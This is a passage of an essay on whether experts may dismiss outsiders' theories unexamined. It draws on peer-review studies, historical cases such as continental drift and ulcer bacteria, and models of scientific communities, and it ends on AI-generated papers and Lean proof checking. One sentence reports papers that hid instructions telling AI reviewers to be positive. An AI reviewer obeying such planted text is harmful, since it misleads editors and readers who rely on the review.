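If a friend asks about the stranger's theory, a lay reader can reasonably answer, "It's very probably false, and I haven't checked." The reader can judge it very probably false without examining it, based on how rarely such theories succeed, the physicists' record, and any measurements the theory contradicts. Unlike Alexander's blanket refusal, "very probably" allows for the small chance that the stranger is right.

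When a lay reader admits "I haven't checked", the friend knows how much weight to give the opinion. If a thousand lay readers disbelieve the theory because one physicist does, they are followers in Goldman's sense, and together they provide no more evidence than the physicist. If they all sound as though they had examined the theory, the friend will take them for independent judges and become far too confident that the theory is wrong. The friend also learns from the admission what should change the lay reader's mind. If several physicists independently examine the theory and find that it works, the lay reader has no separate grounds for disagreeing with them.

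## What has science lost by refusing to look?

Anyone who dismisses theories unread will sometimes dismiss a true one. People who defend outsiders usually make this point with famous cases, such as Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move, but those cases don't show how often experts reject true theories. To learn that, someone has to start with everything an institution rejected and find out what became of it.

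### A thousand medical manuscripts

The sociologist Kyle Siler and his colleagues Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, Annals of Internal Medicine, the British Medical Journal and The Lancet. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. Editors turned down more than 700 of these without sending them to a reviewer, a practice called desk rejection.

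According to the team's abstract, reprinted in *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), 808 of the manuscripts were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without review.

On average, though, the editors chose well. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the 62 accepted articles were cited more on average than the rejected ones, and that manuscripts rejected after review were cited more than those rejected before it. The journals accepted about 8% of the 808 manuscripts, so even random selection would have accepted only one of the top 14 on average, with about a one-in-three chance (0.923¹⁴) of accepting none. At least three-quarters of all the rejections were desk rejections, so it isn't surprising that 12 of the 14 were. The editors could evidently recognise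 weak papers, but they seem to have been no better than chance at spotting exceptional ones, though 14 papers are too few to be sure.

Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not whether it is true. A paper that describes a useful method can receive thousands of citations without reporting anything surprising. Bloom (2014) replied to the study in *Peer review and gatekeeping* as executive editor of The BMJ, one of the three journals. She wrote that its editors choose research for its likely effect on clinical practice and the breadth of its interest, so a sound paper may be wrong for their readers. She also distinguished two jobs that people group together as peer review. Specialists assess whether the work is technically sound, while editors select what will interest their readers, so an editor may desk-reject a paper without doubting its findings.

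Larger studies give a more favourable picture of editors' judgment. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed authors about where they had first submitted 10,580 papers that appeared in 146 ecology journals. Of the rejected papers that moved to less prominent journals, only 3.8% gained more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. By definition, about half of a journal's own articles exceed that median. Papers that ended up in the most cited tenth for their journal were only 23% as likely as the rest to have been desk-rejected. However, Paine and Fox both edit journals in the sample, and their survey missed papers that never appeared in an indexed journal. Citation counts also make editors' judgment look better than it is, because researchers read and cite prominent journals more.

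*Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* comes closer to testing dismissal without review. Other journals published 485 of the manuscripts that the journal had rejected, and it had rejected all but 17 of them without review. Only 13 of the rejected manuscripts received more than five citations in the following year, compared with 80 of the 110 articles that the journal had published.

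Strict peer review may reject some of the best work along with the worst. The Scientist reports a comparison of more than 2,600 papers in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which let members contribute their own papers under a lighter form of review. Papers that went through standard review received more citations on average but were less likely to be exceptional. However, Academy members are among the most established scientists, so the comparison is limited as evidence about how reviewers treat outsiders.

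For most rejected papers, the measurable harm was delay. In Paine and Fox's survey, papers with at least one rejection took an average of 478 days to appear, and each rejection added about 234 days. Siler's 14 papers were all published elsewhere, so medicine didn't lose them. Nobody can say whether the 200 or so manuscripts that never appeared included anything important.

These studies followed manuscripts by working researchers, few of whom were trying to overturn a science, so we can infer little from their rates about the stranger's 200 pages, though the same editors' habits affect those pages too. An analysis of papers from 2015 to 2020 found that editors rejected about 80% of submissions to Science before review, according to the University of Vermont. At Science and its sister journal Science Advances, authors at the most prestigious institutions had 11.6% of their papers accepted,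 against 3.4% for those at the least prestigious. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this gap reflected quality and how much status, although the experiment with Vernon Smith's manuscript showed that a name alone can matter.

### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist who later became a philosopher, spent years defending a theory that leading scientists had rejected. He told the story in the journal Science in 1963, in an article on the uses and dangers of scientific authority.

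Polanyi's theory was about adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to the surface of a solid. In 1914 he proposed that the surface attracts molecules with a force that depends on their distance from it and not on the other molecules present. The gas could then condense on the surface in several layers. *The Advantage and Disadvantage of Peripheral Ignorance* (2010) notes that Polanyi hadn't heard of the rival theory that the American chemist Irving Langmuir was developing.

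Langmuir assumed a layer only one molecule thick. If θ is the share of the surface that molecules cover and P is the gas pressure, they land on bare surface at a rate proportional to P(1 − θ) and leave at a rate proportional to θ. When the two rates balance,

θ = αP / (1 + αP)

where α is a constant for the particular gas and surface. However high the pressure, θ never exceeds 1, because there is no second layer. Langmuir supported this equation with convincing experiments, and Polanyi had no equation of that kind to offer.

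In 1921 Polanyi presented his theory at Fritz Haber's institute in Berlin, a world centre of chemistry. Haber, a Nobel laureate, had invited Albert Einstein to listen. *Polányi kontra Einstein*, by the historian Gábor Palló, describes how both men rejected the theory and criticised Polanyi for ignoring recent work on the forces between molecules. Physicists then believed that only electrical forces could attract one molecule to another, and that the first layer of molecules would shield any further layers from the surface. Polanyi later wrote that he had barely survived the occasion professionally.

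In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate the missing force, a weak attraction that acts even between atoms with no electrical charge or polarity. Other molecules don't shield it, and it reaches far enough to hold more than one layer. Polanyi worked with London to apply it to adsorption and thought he had won. But most chemists had lost interest in the problem by then, and Langmuir argued against multiple layers in his 1932 Nobel lecture. Polanyi's theory was slow to reach the textbooks. Chemists now use Langmuir's approach where molecules bond chemically to a surface and multilayer theories where the attraction is weaker, so Polanyi was right about a large class of cases, though not all.

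Even so, Polanyi defended the authority that had rejected him. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how nature works, and that they must presume evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't yet explain it. Otherwise they would spend their time investigating errors, and journals would fill with nonsense. In the closing passage, which Jones reprints in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi says that scientists have to work under an orthodoxy that tolerates "only a limited degree of dissent". He objected to Bertrand Russell's claim that science had succeeded by replacing authority with observation and inference. He thought this claim hid the risks that dissenters take, and he wanted scientists to admit that they rely on authority. A Mars Hill Audio summary adds his example of quantum theory, which took eleven years to gain final acceptance after Max Planck proposed it in 1900.

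Polanyi's own case supports only part of this defence. Haber and Einstein heard him out and gave physical reasons for rejecting the theory, so the case shows that authorities can reasonably reject a true theory after examining it, but not that they may refuse to hear it. Their authority was also less complete than he made it sound. According to Palló, the specialists in Haber's institute were happy with Polanyi's approach, which resembled their own, and took little notice of their famous colleagues' objections. Haber valued Polanyi's work on crystals and hired him in 1923 to run a department, where he could go on testing his theory. A newcomer who had nothing but the rejected theory might have had to leave science.

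The presumption against contrary evidence also causes trouble when evidence accumulates. Suppose a theory starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and ten independent results each favour it with a likelihood ratio of 3. One result raises the odds only to 3 to 1,000, so a busy scientist can sensibly carry on as before. All ten multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the theory about 59 times as likely to be true as false. Scientists who disregard and forget each result as it arrives will never notice that the theory has become likely. Polanyi's rule is therefore safe only if someone keeps track of the results that others disregard.

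He also admitted that he would never have conceived the theory, or worked so hard to confirm it, if he had known more about the physics of the day. His isolation in Budapest had protected the idea from objections that were strong but mistaken. (Some models of scientific communities similarly suggest that well-connected researchers can abandon a true theory too soon.) His son John, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, however, blamed the decades of rejection on his father's amateurism.

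### Continental drift

Geologists insulted the meteorologist Wegener, but they also examined his theory of continental drift. In the popular version of the story, they laughed at him and ignored him for half a century. Discover's *Continental Drift* does quote the president of the American Philosophical Society, who called the theory "utter, damned rot". But the physicist James Trefil writes that Wegener's 1915 book "was hardly ignored" and that people debated it widely in Germany. *American Intransigence* (2007) finds extensive discussion in the United States even before the New York symposium of 1926.

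The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, denies another common explanation, that geologists rejected drift because nobody could say what moved the continents. Scientists proposed several mechanisms and debated them seriously. The British geologist Arthur Holmes came close to the modern explanation when he suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, which carry the continents along. Geologists widely read and cited his papers, and many thought he had found the cause.

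Oreskes gives three other reasons why Americans in particular rejected the theory. They believed that good scientists weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and they thought Wegener had started with his conclusion and then looked for support. They also disliked how much he tried to unify. Finally, they interpreted past climates by assuming that the present is a guide to the past, but in Wegener's theory the present arrangement of land and sea was only one of many.

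Their third reason was a conflict with tested science. Measurements of gravity show that mountains float on denser material below, as ice floats on water. One explanation was that the crust varies in density, another that it varies in thickness. American surveyors had used the density explanation to make precise predictions. Drift seemed incompatible with that explanation but was compatible with the other. The Americans treated a conflict with their preferred explanation as a conflict with the measurements. The physicist could make the same mistake by rejecting the stranger's theory because it contradicts a familiar interpretation of quantum mechanics.

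Historians still disagree about how reasonable the rejection was. *Discover* grants that many of the criticisms in 1926 were valid, especially those of Wegener's suggestion that the Earth's rotation or the tides push the continents. *American Intransigence* denies that the critics' papers justified rejecting every theory of moving continents. A bad mechanism is a reason to reject only that mechanism. Pellegrini (2019) surveys writers who call the theory immature or think that scientists lacked the technology to test it rigorously.

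Geologists took about fifty years after Wegener's book to accept that continents move. In the 1950s, British geophysicists trying to understand the Earth's magnetic field found magnetic evidence in rocks that continents had moved. If new sea floor spreads outwards from mid-ocean ridges while the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry parallel magnetic stripes. By 1966, ocean surveys had confirmed this prediction too.

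Geologists did misdirected work because they were slow to accept continental drift. In 1933 two Americans explained the matching fossils on distant continents by proposing narrow land bridges that had since sunk. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but the idea was popular and largely ended the American debate for two decades. Even if geologists had believed Wegener in 1926, they could not have done the ocean surveys then, because the surveys depended on later technology and naval funding. The avoidable part of the delay was therefore probably much shorter than fifty years, though geologists might have looked for magnetic evidence sooner if they had been more curious.

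### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that bacteria can cause ulcers is the favourite modern example of experts refusing to listen. Weintraub (2010) writes in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* that the medical elite were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Kao (2000) says the idea was widely ridiculed at first.

Doctors ridiculed the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, but researchers also examined it quickly. In 1983 The Lancet published two Australians' reports of a stomach bacterium, now called Helicobacter pylori, and within a few years laboratories in several countries had found it in ulcer patients. This was only weak evidence that it caused ulcers, because it also lives in a large share of people who never get one. The bacterium might have been harmless, or have moved into stomachs that were already damaged.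 In a 2004 article, the physician Kimball Atwood called the story of the Australians' ostracism a myth and argued that scientists had accepted the theory about as fast as the evidence allowed.

In his best-known experiment, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. This result is also exaggerated in both Kao and Weintraub's headline, which report that he developed ulcers. The experiment showed that the bacteria could cause disease, but not that they caused ulcers. Better evidence came in 1988, when Marshall, Warren and colleagues reported a double-blind trial with 100 patients. Ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria after treatment, but in only 21% of those who no longer had them.

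A timeline by the CDC, the American public health agency, dates the discovery to 1982 and the official American consensus to 1994, twelve years later. Ordinary practice changed more slowly. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, says decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics to these patients, though she was writing only 22 years after 1983.

Delay did more harm here than in the other histories. On the trial's figures, for every 100 patients whose infection doctors could have cured but didn't, about 63 more had another ulcer within a year than if they had been cured. Some bled or lost part of their stomach. But doctors who prescribed antibiotics to every ulcer patient in 1983 would have had very little evidence to act on, and most such guesses about the cause of a disease are wrong. The delay is hardest to excuse after good trials had confirmed the theory, when many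 doctors still hadn't heard of the results or hadn't changed how they treated ulcers.

### Stones from the sky

Eighteenth-century scientists often discounted reports of stones falling from the sky because of who made them, usually peasants, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. There is therefore some truth in the popular story that these scientists refused to believe the reports because only peasants had seen the stones fall.

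People who dismissed reports of falling stones also had a better reason to doubt them. Smithsonian Magazine cites the historian Ursula Marvin, who found that these reports were handed down alongside reports of rains of blood, milk, wool and flesh. Anyone who judged the reports of stones by the record of similar claims would have thought them very unlikely to be true. That was a reasonable way to judge them, even though the claim about stones was the one that turned out to be true.

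In 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed a stone reported to have fallen and concluded for the Paris Academy of Sciences that it had not. According to *A Missed Connection*, they remarked that "true physicists" had always doubted such stones, and saw nothing in the analysis to change that opinion. Their test could hardly have changed it, because an unusual stone might come from anywhere and one specimen can't reveal what fallen stones have in common. When the English chemist Edward Howard compared several in 1802, he found that they resembled one another, differed from known rocks of the Earth's crust, and contained nickel. In the break-even rule, d is the chance of recognising a true theory. Lavoisier's examination had a very low d, so it was little better than not looking.

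The physicist Ernst Chladni argued in 1794 that meteorites come from space. On 26 April 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot interviewed witnesses at length and mapped the stones, which lay in an ellipse 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, aligned with the fireball's path. The American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky* says that Biot's report persuaded most scientists. NZ Skeptics points out that Chladni waited only about ten years, which is quick for such a strange idea. The delay was 31 years if counted from Lavoisier's report, and it held back the study of meteorites by a generation, though it's hard to think of anyone it injured.

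### What stories of vindication leave out

Polanyi, Wegener, Marshall and Chladni appear in books about rejected genius because they turned out to be right. Such books leave out the dissenters who were wrong, so they don't show how often rejected theories are true. If scientists have rejected 100,000 theories, there are 100 stories to choose from if 1 in 1,000 was true, and ten if only 1 in 10,000 was. Four good stories are easy to find either way, so finding them is almost no evidence for the higher rate. They do show that experts sometimes reject a true theory.

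The dissenters were also poor examples of outsiders. Polanyi had a doctorate in chemistry, and Marshall and Warren were hospital doctors working on their own patients. Wegener and Chladni were working outside their own fields, but both were established scientists, and Wegener had written a pioneering textbook on the physics of the atmosphere. All of them published their evidence where specialists could test it. A mention of Wegener in the stranger's covering letter gives the physicist no evidence about the stranger's theory.

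The missing cases become easier to see if we sort theories by whether anyone examined them and whether they were true.

| | True theory | False theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed unexamined** | Historians learn of it only if someone later reaches the same idea or finds the old manuscript | Historians hardly ever hear of it |
| **Examined** | Historians record it well, especially if experts rejected it at first | Historians record it if the refutation or the quarrel was interesting |

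The four histories belong mainly in the bottom left cell, including those that people tell as stories of refusal to look. Scientists examined the theories and rejected them, sometimes because of a weak test or for a poor reason. Only the villagers' reports of falling stones clearly belong in the top row. The histories are therefore better evidence that examination can fail than that dismissal does harm. An examiner who shares the field's mistaken assumptions, as Einstein and Haber did, may reject a true theory even after reading all of it.

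The top right cell is surely the largest. It holds nearly everything in the Berkeley cabinet and the manuscripts that the cosmologist threw out before changing universities. Historians don't record the time physicists saved by not reading them. A few false theories, like Velikovsky's, are famous, but mostly because of the arguments they caused. Leaving this cell out makes dissenters look far more reliable than they are.

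The top left cell distorts the record in the opposite direction. If a true theory was dismissed in 1950 and nobody has thought of it since, historians cannot count it, so the known losses are a minimum. Some lost theories are rediscovered. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists made little use of them until others reached similar results in 1900. Rediscovery limits the damage, since someone else can still find a true theory. It also means that science has already recovered most of the losses we know about.

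To estimate the rest, someone would have to draw dismissed theories at random and have specialists examine them properly. To rule out with 95% confidence that as many as 1 in 1,000 are correct, the specialists would need to examine about 3,000 manuscripts and find every one false. At ten hours each, that would take one physicist about fifteen years of full-time work.

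## Who examines new theories if everyone may refuse?

Nobody is likely to volunteer for those fifteen years of reading. Each physicist can reasonably leave the stranger's manuscript unopened, but if they all do, they will never find out whether the theory was right.

Sarah Constantin described this problem in 2010 in *What is bunk?* Someone who can't assess an odd claim usually asks whether respectable scientists reject it. That makes sense only if some of those scientists have investigated the claim. If each of them rejects it because the others do, their agreement is no evidence of whether it is true. Constantin adds that scientists who take a closer look risk being seen as cranks. People who distrust any scientist with an interest in such claims therefore lose their grounds for rejecting the claims.

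A likelihood ratio shows how much depends on whether anyone looked. Let q be the probability that a competent physicist has examined the theory. Suppose that such a physicist always rejects a false theory and mistakenly rejects 20% of true ones, and that physicists ignore any theory nobody has examined. Physicists then never accept a false theory. They fail to accept a true one with probability (1 − q) + 0.2q, so their failure to accept a theory has a likelihood ratio of

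(1 − q) + 0.2q = 1 − 0.8q

If q is 90%, the ratio is 0.28, and the odds that the theory is true fall by almost three-quarters. If q is 1%, the ratio is 0.992, and the odds fall by less than 1%. The number of physicists who ignore the theory makes no difference. Almost certainly nobody has examined the stranger's manuscript, so the profession's silence gives a lay reader almost no additional reason to disbelieve it.

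Everyone who consults a consensus hopes that somebody else has done the work. Constantin calls this a free-rider problem, and she calls the person who does the work a "poor dogged sap". The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a similar situation in 1985 under the name of the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of N physicists would gain b from a reliable verdict, whoever supplies it, and that reaching one costs c. A physicist has no preference between looking and waiting when c equals b times the chance that none of the others looks. If they all look with the same probability and are all in this position, then

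probability that nobody looks = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

If b is ten times c, the probability that nobody examines the theory is 1% for two physicists, about 8% for ten, and almost 10% for a thousand. Having more people who could examine it makes it less likely that anyone will do so. If the risk to a physicist's reputation doubles c, the probability for a thousand physicists rises to almost 20%.

When the effort of examining a theory (c) is greater than the benefit to each person (b), nobody examines it, even if the field as a whole would gain. Ten hours spent on a manuscript might save a thousand physicists one minute each, or about seventeen hours in total, but no physicist would give up ten hours to save one minute. Constantin therefore wants more incentives for people who examine new theories.

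### The Paris Academy and the circle-squarers

In eighteenth-century France, people who wrote strange mathematics could usually get someone to read it. The Paris Academy of Sciences assigned members to report on papers sent in by the public, and its approval was the best guarantee of quality an author could get. Many authors claimed to have squared the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle.

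*Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie* (Jacob, 2005) traces how the Academy came to stop reading papers on squaring the circle. It had received more than 300 of them since 1686. In 1775 Louis Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, sent another, after the Academy had harshly criticised his earlier attempt. He gave π as 256/81, or about 3.16, and took the square root of a quantity to be one eighth of it. On 3 May the academicians voted to stop accepting or examining papers on squaring the circle, trisecting the angle or perpetual motion.

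The Academy published four reasons. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had proved that nobody could square an arbitrary sector of a circle, which suggested that squaring the whole circle was impossible too. More than seventy years of experience had convinced the academicians that criticising the papers was useless, because the authors never gave up. A rumour held that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and a public declaration would help end it. Finally, the obsession had ruined several families, so the Academy thought it humane to discourage it.

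Jacob thinks the last reason is exaggerated, because only about ten of some 150 authors defended their work unreasonably. The rumour of a reward did circulate, but only about a tenth of the authors asked for one. A rich magistrate, Jean-Baptiste Rouillé de Meslay, had left the Academy money for two prizes, one of them for better ways to find longitude at sea. In 1717 a periodical wrongly reported that he had also left 10,000 livres for work on squaring the circle.

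None of the four reasons proved that squaring the circle is impossible. In 1768 Johann Heinrich Lambert had shown that π is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers, but few people noticed, and irrationality alone does not rule out a construction. The square root of 2 is irrational too, and anyone can construct it by drawing the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. Lindemann first proved the impossibility in 1882, so for 107 years the ban rested on experience and partial arguments. The academicians knew they had no proof. One of their volumes had stated in 1701 that geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they allowed themselves to judge by strong probability.

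They had also disagreed for decades about what they owed the authors. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, a leading mathematician and an editor of the *Encyclopédie*, wrote six reports between 1742 and 1745 on ten papers by a monk named Ancelot, all of which contained the same error. After that he stopped explaining. He wrote only that one paper was worth nothing, and he took 87 days to write four lines on another, when his colleagues took about ten days on average. Other members thought the authors could learn. Alexandre Pingré tested one author's formula on three arcs and showed that it gave three different values of π. Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, a former mathematics teacher, handled almost all the circle-squaring papers for more than ten years.

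The Academy had dozens of members but had come to depend on the patience of one dogged investigator, Jeaurat. He had much less time after he took over its astronomical yearbook in 1775. Jacob thinks the ban could have come around 1750 if members like Jeaurat had not felt a duty to teach.

Before the ban, the Academy had tried to spend less effort on circle-squaring papers. From 1745 it usually assigned one examiner to each, although most of its other papers had two or more. It also left some papers unanswered, and in 1754 a third of those it "forgot" were about squaring the circle. Some examiners tried being rude. François Nicole more usefully calculated tables of polygons that fit just inside and just outside a circle. π has to lie between the values the two polygons give, so an examiner could reject most claims at a glance. One author, Clerget, gave π as 672416761/214036900, or about 3.14159269,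 but Nicole's table showed that π is less than 3.14159267.

Clerget replied in print that Nicole's rounding had made the tables wrong, and that Nicole was both judge and party in the dispute. A notary named Dumont complained in February 1775 that the Academy owed its correspondents at least an acknowledgement. After the ban, an inventor called Vausenville took the Academy to court for 150,000 livres, which he believed Rouillé de Meslay had left for squaring the circle. The journalist Simon Linguet compared the ban to a synod's decision to stop answering its clergy's questions, and he too suspected that the Academy wanted to keep the money. The astronomer Jérôme Lalande had to explain in a newspaper that the will never mentioned the circle. The Academy kept receiving papers, including one in 1785 from a man who had heard there was a prize.

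In 1783 the academy in Lyon adopted the same policy and cited Paris as its model. Its refusal had good evidence behind it, because the Paris academicians had already examined hundreds of claimed solutions. The ban lost mathematics no solutions, because none exist. It was also narrow. In 1777 the Paris academicians still examined a purported proof that squaring the circle is impossible. A valid proof would have been a real advance, but this one turned out to be worthless. A refusal to read any theory by an outsider would cover many different claims, most of which nobody has ever checked.

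### Kitcher's division of labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do badly even though each of its members chooses sensibly. Suppose 100 scientists can take two approaches to a problem, at most one of which will work. The favoured approach has a 61% chance of success if all 100 pursue it and a 60% chance if 90 do. The other has a 5% chance if ten pursue it. The chance of solving the problem is therefore 61% if everyone picks the more promising approach, but 65% if ten people switch to the other.

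Kitcher thought that ambition could lead some of them to switch. Suppose the people behind the winning approach share the credit equally. If all 100 scientists work on the favoured approach, each can expect 0.61% of the credit. If five people on the unlikely approach would have a 4% chance of success, each of them can expect 0.8%, so they gain by switching. But by the time ten have switched, each of them can expect only 0.5%, less than the 0.67% that each of the remaining 90 can expect. So more than five scientists but fewer than ten would switch out of self-interest. That is still better for the community than if all 100 cared only about backing the likelier theory.

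This helps a theory that already has a few per cent chance of success, but it does little for the stranger's manuscript, because ten scientists can expect to achieve far more elsewhere than on a theory with one chance in a million. Kitcher's incentive also rewards only people who succeed with an unlikely theory, so a physicist who reads a hundred manuscripts and correctly finds them all false gets no reward from it.

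### Zollman's network of scientists

Even if some scientists try an unlikely theory, they may give up on it too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to study this problem in articles from 2007 and 2010. A story about doctors can illustrate the model.

1. An old treatment works half the time. A new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which.
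2. Each doctor begins with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
3. In each round, doctors whose credence is above 50% use the new treatment. The others use the old one and learn nothing about the new one.
4. Each doctor then applies Bayes's rule to their own results and to those of the doctors they are in contact with.
5. The rounds continue until nobody uses the new treatment or everyone is almost sure that it is better.

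When the new treatment was better, groups in which each doctor heard from only two neighbours discovered this more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. In a fully connected group, an unlucky run of early results reaches all the doctors at once. If they all return to the old treatment, they gather no further evidence about the new one that could correct their mistake. Zollman's historical example is a 1954 study that found no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach samples and helped to end interest in a bacterial cause of ulcers for decades.

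A simplified version shows the effect without a computer. Suppose ten doctors know that the new treatment succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. The truth is 60%, and all ten begin with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If failures ever outnumber successes by three, the odds drop to about 0.9 to 1 and the doctors stop. The chance that this ever happens is

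(0.4/0.6)³ = 8/27, or about 30%

If the doctors treat patients one at a time and everyone learns each result at once, they share a single record, so there is a 30% chance that all ten abandon the better treatment. If they never communicate, each still has a 30% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all ten do is only about 1 in 190,000. However, about three of the ten will abandon it wrongly and never hear that the others succeeded. They would do best to work separately for a while and then compare results.

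Later work shows that the effect depends heavily on the model's settings. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that it appears only when the problem is hard, with small groups, little data and two options that are almost equally good. The simplified version also depends on the amount of data. If each of the ten doctors treats 100 patients before anyone publishes, the chance that the 1,000 results mislead them is less than one in a billion. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed other assumptions and concluded in 2020 that the effect of close contact varies greatly with the circumstances. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can protect a theory as effectively as poor communication can, but that the two together keep a community divided for too long.

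So the model describes a danger for sweeping theories, because the evidence about them is often as scarce as in Zollman's simulations, but it doesn't show that scientists in general should talk less. One physicist's quick verdict may be the only one a theory receives, and if that verdict circulates widely, nobody else will check it. After Oppenheim publicly rejected Chandrasekaran's paper on quantum gravity, Mogni worked through the argument anyway, but few outsiders' theories get a second reader.

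### More papers for the same readers

AI has made papers much easier to write. In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in the journal Science that researchers who had started using language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the server where physicists and mathematicians share their work before peer review. On servers for biology and social science, the increase was more than half. Complex prose used to be a sign that a paper would get published, but papers written with AI were less likely to be published if their prose was complex.

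Peter Woit counted new arXiv papers in theoretical high-energy physics, a field that receives many of the sweeping theories. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit (2026) reported about a third more than in earlier years, and 49% more in August 2026 than a year before. The count doesn't show how many of them AI wrote, and few authors said they relied on AI's results. From a quick look, Woit thought the papers had become less interesting. Several physicists who replied found the AI tools valuable. Chethan Krishnan said the tools had made it much easier to enter an unfamiliar subfield. Emil Martinec half-joked that AI makes mistakes ten times faster than he can, and hoped it would also help sort through the useless results.

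*We are in the era of Science Slop* predicts that AI will make many great scientists greater, but also make real breakthroughs harder to find among bad papers. Commenters on *Theoretical Physics Slop* discussed an early case, a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu whose main idea came from GPT-5. One commenter expected a great many automatically invented dark particles and modified theories of gravity, and hoped journals would refuse to publish them.

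arXiv has responded by shifting some of the checking to others. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month. Like the Paris Academy, it refused a whole class of papers, though in this case other institutions still read them. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for new authors, most of whom now need an endorsement from an established one. This costs a doctoral student very little. An outsider has to find a specialist willing to vouch for the paper, which is the difficulty outsiders had in the first place.

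Journals face the same pressure. In 2025 publishers including PLOS and Frontiers tightened their rules for studies of public health databases, after formulaic papers based on these databases multiplied. Reviewers have started to use AI too. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, but only 1% of the papers. Some authors have tried to exploit AI reviewing. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

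Whether AI leaves examiners better off depends on whether it cuts the reading time per manuscript by more than it multiplies the number of manuscripts. Suppose a department receives 15 manuscripts a year and needs ten hours for each, or 150 hours in all. If AI multiplies the manuscripts by ten and cuts the reading time to one hour, the department still needs 150 hours. If it multiplies them by a hundred, the department needs 1,500. By the break-even rule, faster checking makes it worth examining theories that are less likely to be true, but only if the AI can still recognise a true one.

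### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics now has a more reliable way to reduce the work of checking. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, and the result does not depend on whether the author is a professor, an amateur or an AI. Editors therefore need not worry that this check favours famous names, as they might with human reviewers.

Until recently, hardly anyone had time to use Lean, because translating an ordinary proof took so long. In September 2026 OpenAI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a Lean proof along with the ordinary one. According to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), quite a few other conjectures recently settled with AI also came with Lean proofs.

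A month later, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians would have needed many years to write that many papers, and no group of mathematicians could read them all quickly. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.

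Lean can't check whether a theorem says what its author claims. Xena gives an attempted Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can see this in seconds, but such errors are much harder to spot when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

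Outsiders can use Lean too. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) told a forum for Lean beginners in July 2025 that he worked outside academia and had proved one of the million-dollar Clay problems, on Yang–Mills theory. His 9,250-line proof relied on a framework of his own called Recognition Science. He said that it contained no extra axioms and no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. If so, his theorem follows from his definitions. Whether he solved the problem depends on whether those definitions describe Yang–Mills theory, and only someone who knows the subject can judge that. Lean greatly reduces the work of examining such a theory, because that person has to read only the definitions and not the whole proof.

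DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think that proof checkers miss most of what mathematicians do. With Alan Perlis, they had argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using its proof. They call OpenAI's release industrial pollution because it uses up a limited supply of human attention. They are right that a proof nobody understands adds little to mathematics beyond its conclusion. But attention is scarce whether or not proofs are formal, and Lean saves the attention people used to spend looking for wrong steps. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 took a more moderate view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, with experts guiding the libraries of definitions.

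### OpenAI's quantum field theories

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced proofs that several of the theories physicists use to describe particles and forces exist mathematically. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by 4 gravitons, explains why this needed proof. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists are happy to calculate with it by making approximations. Mathematicians also want proof that these calculations approximate something precisely defined.

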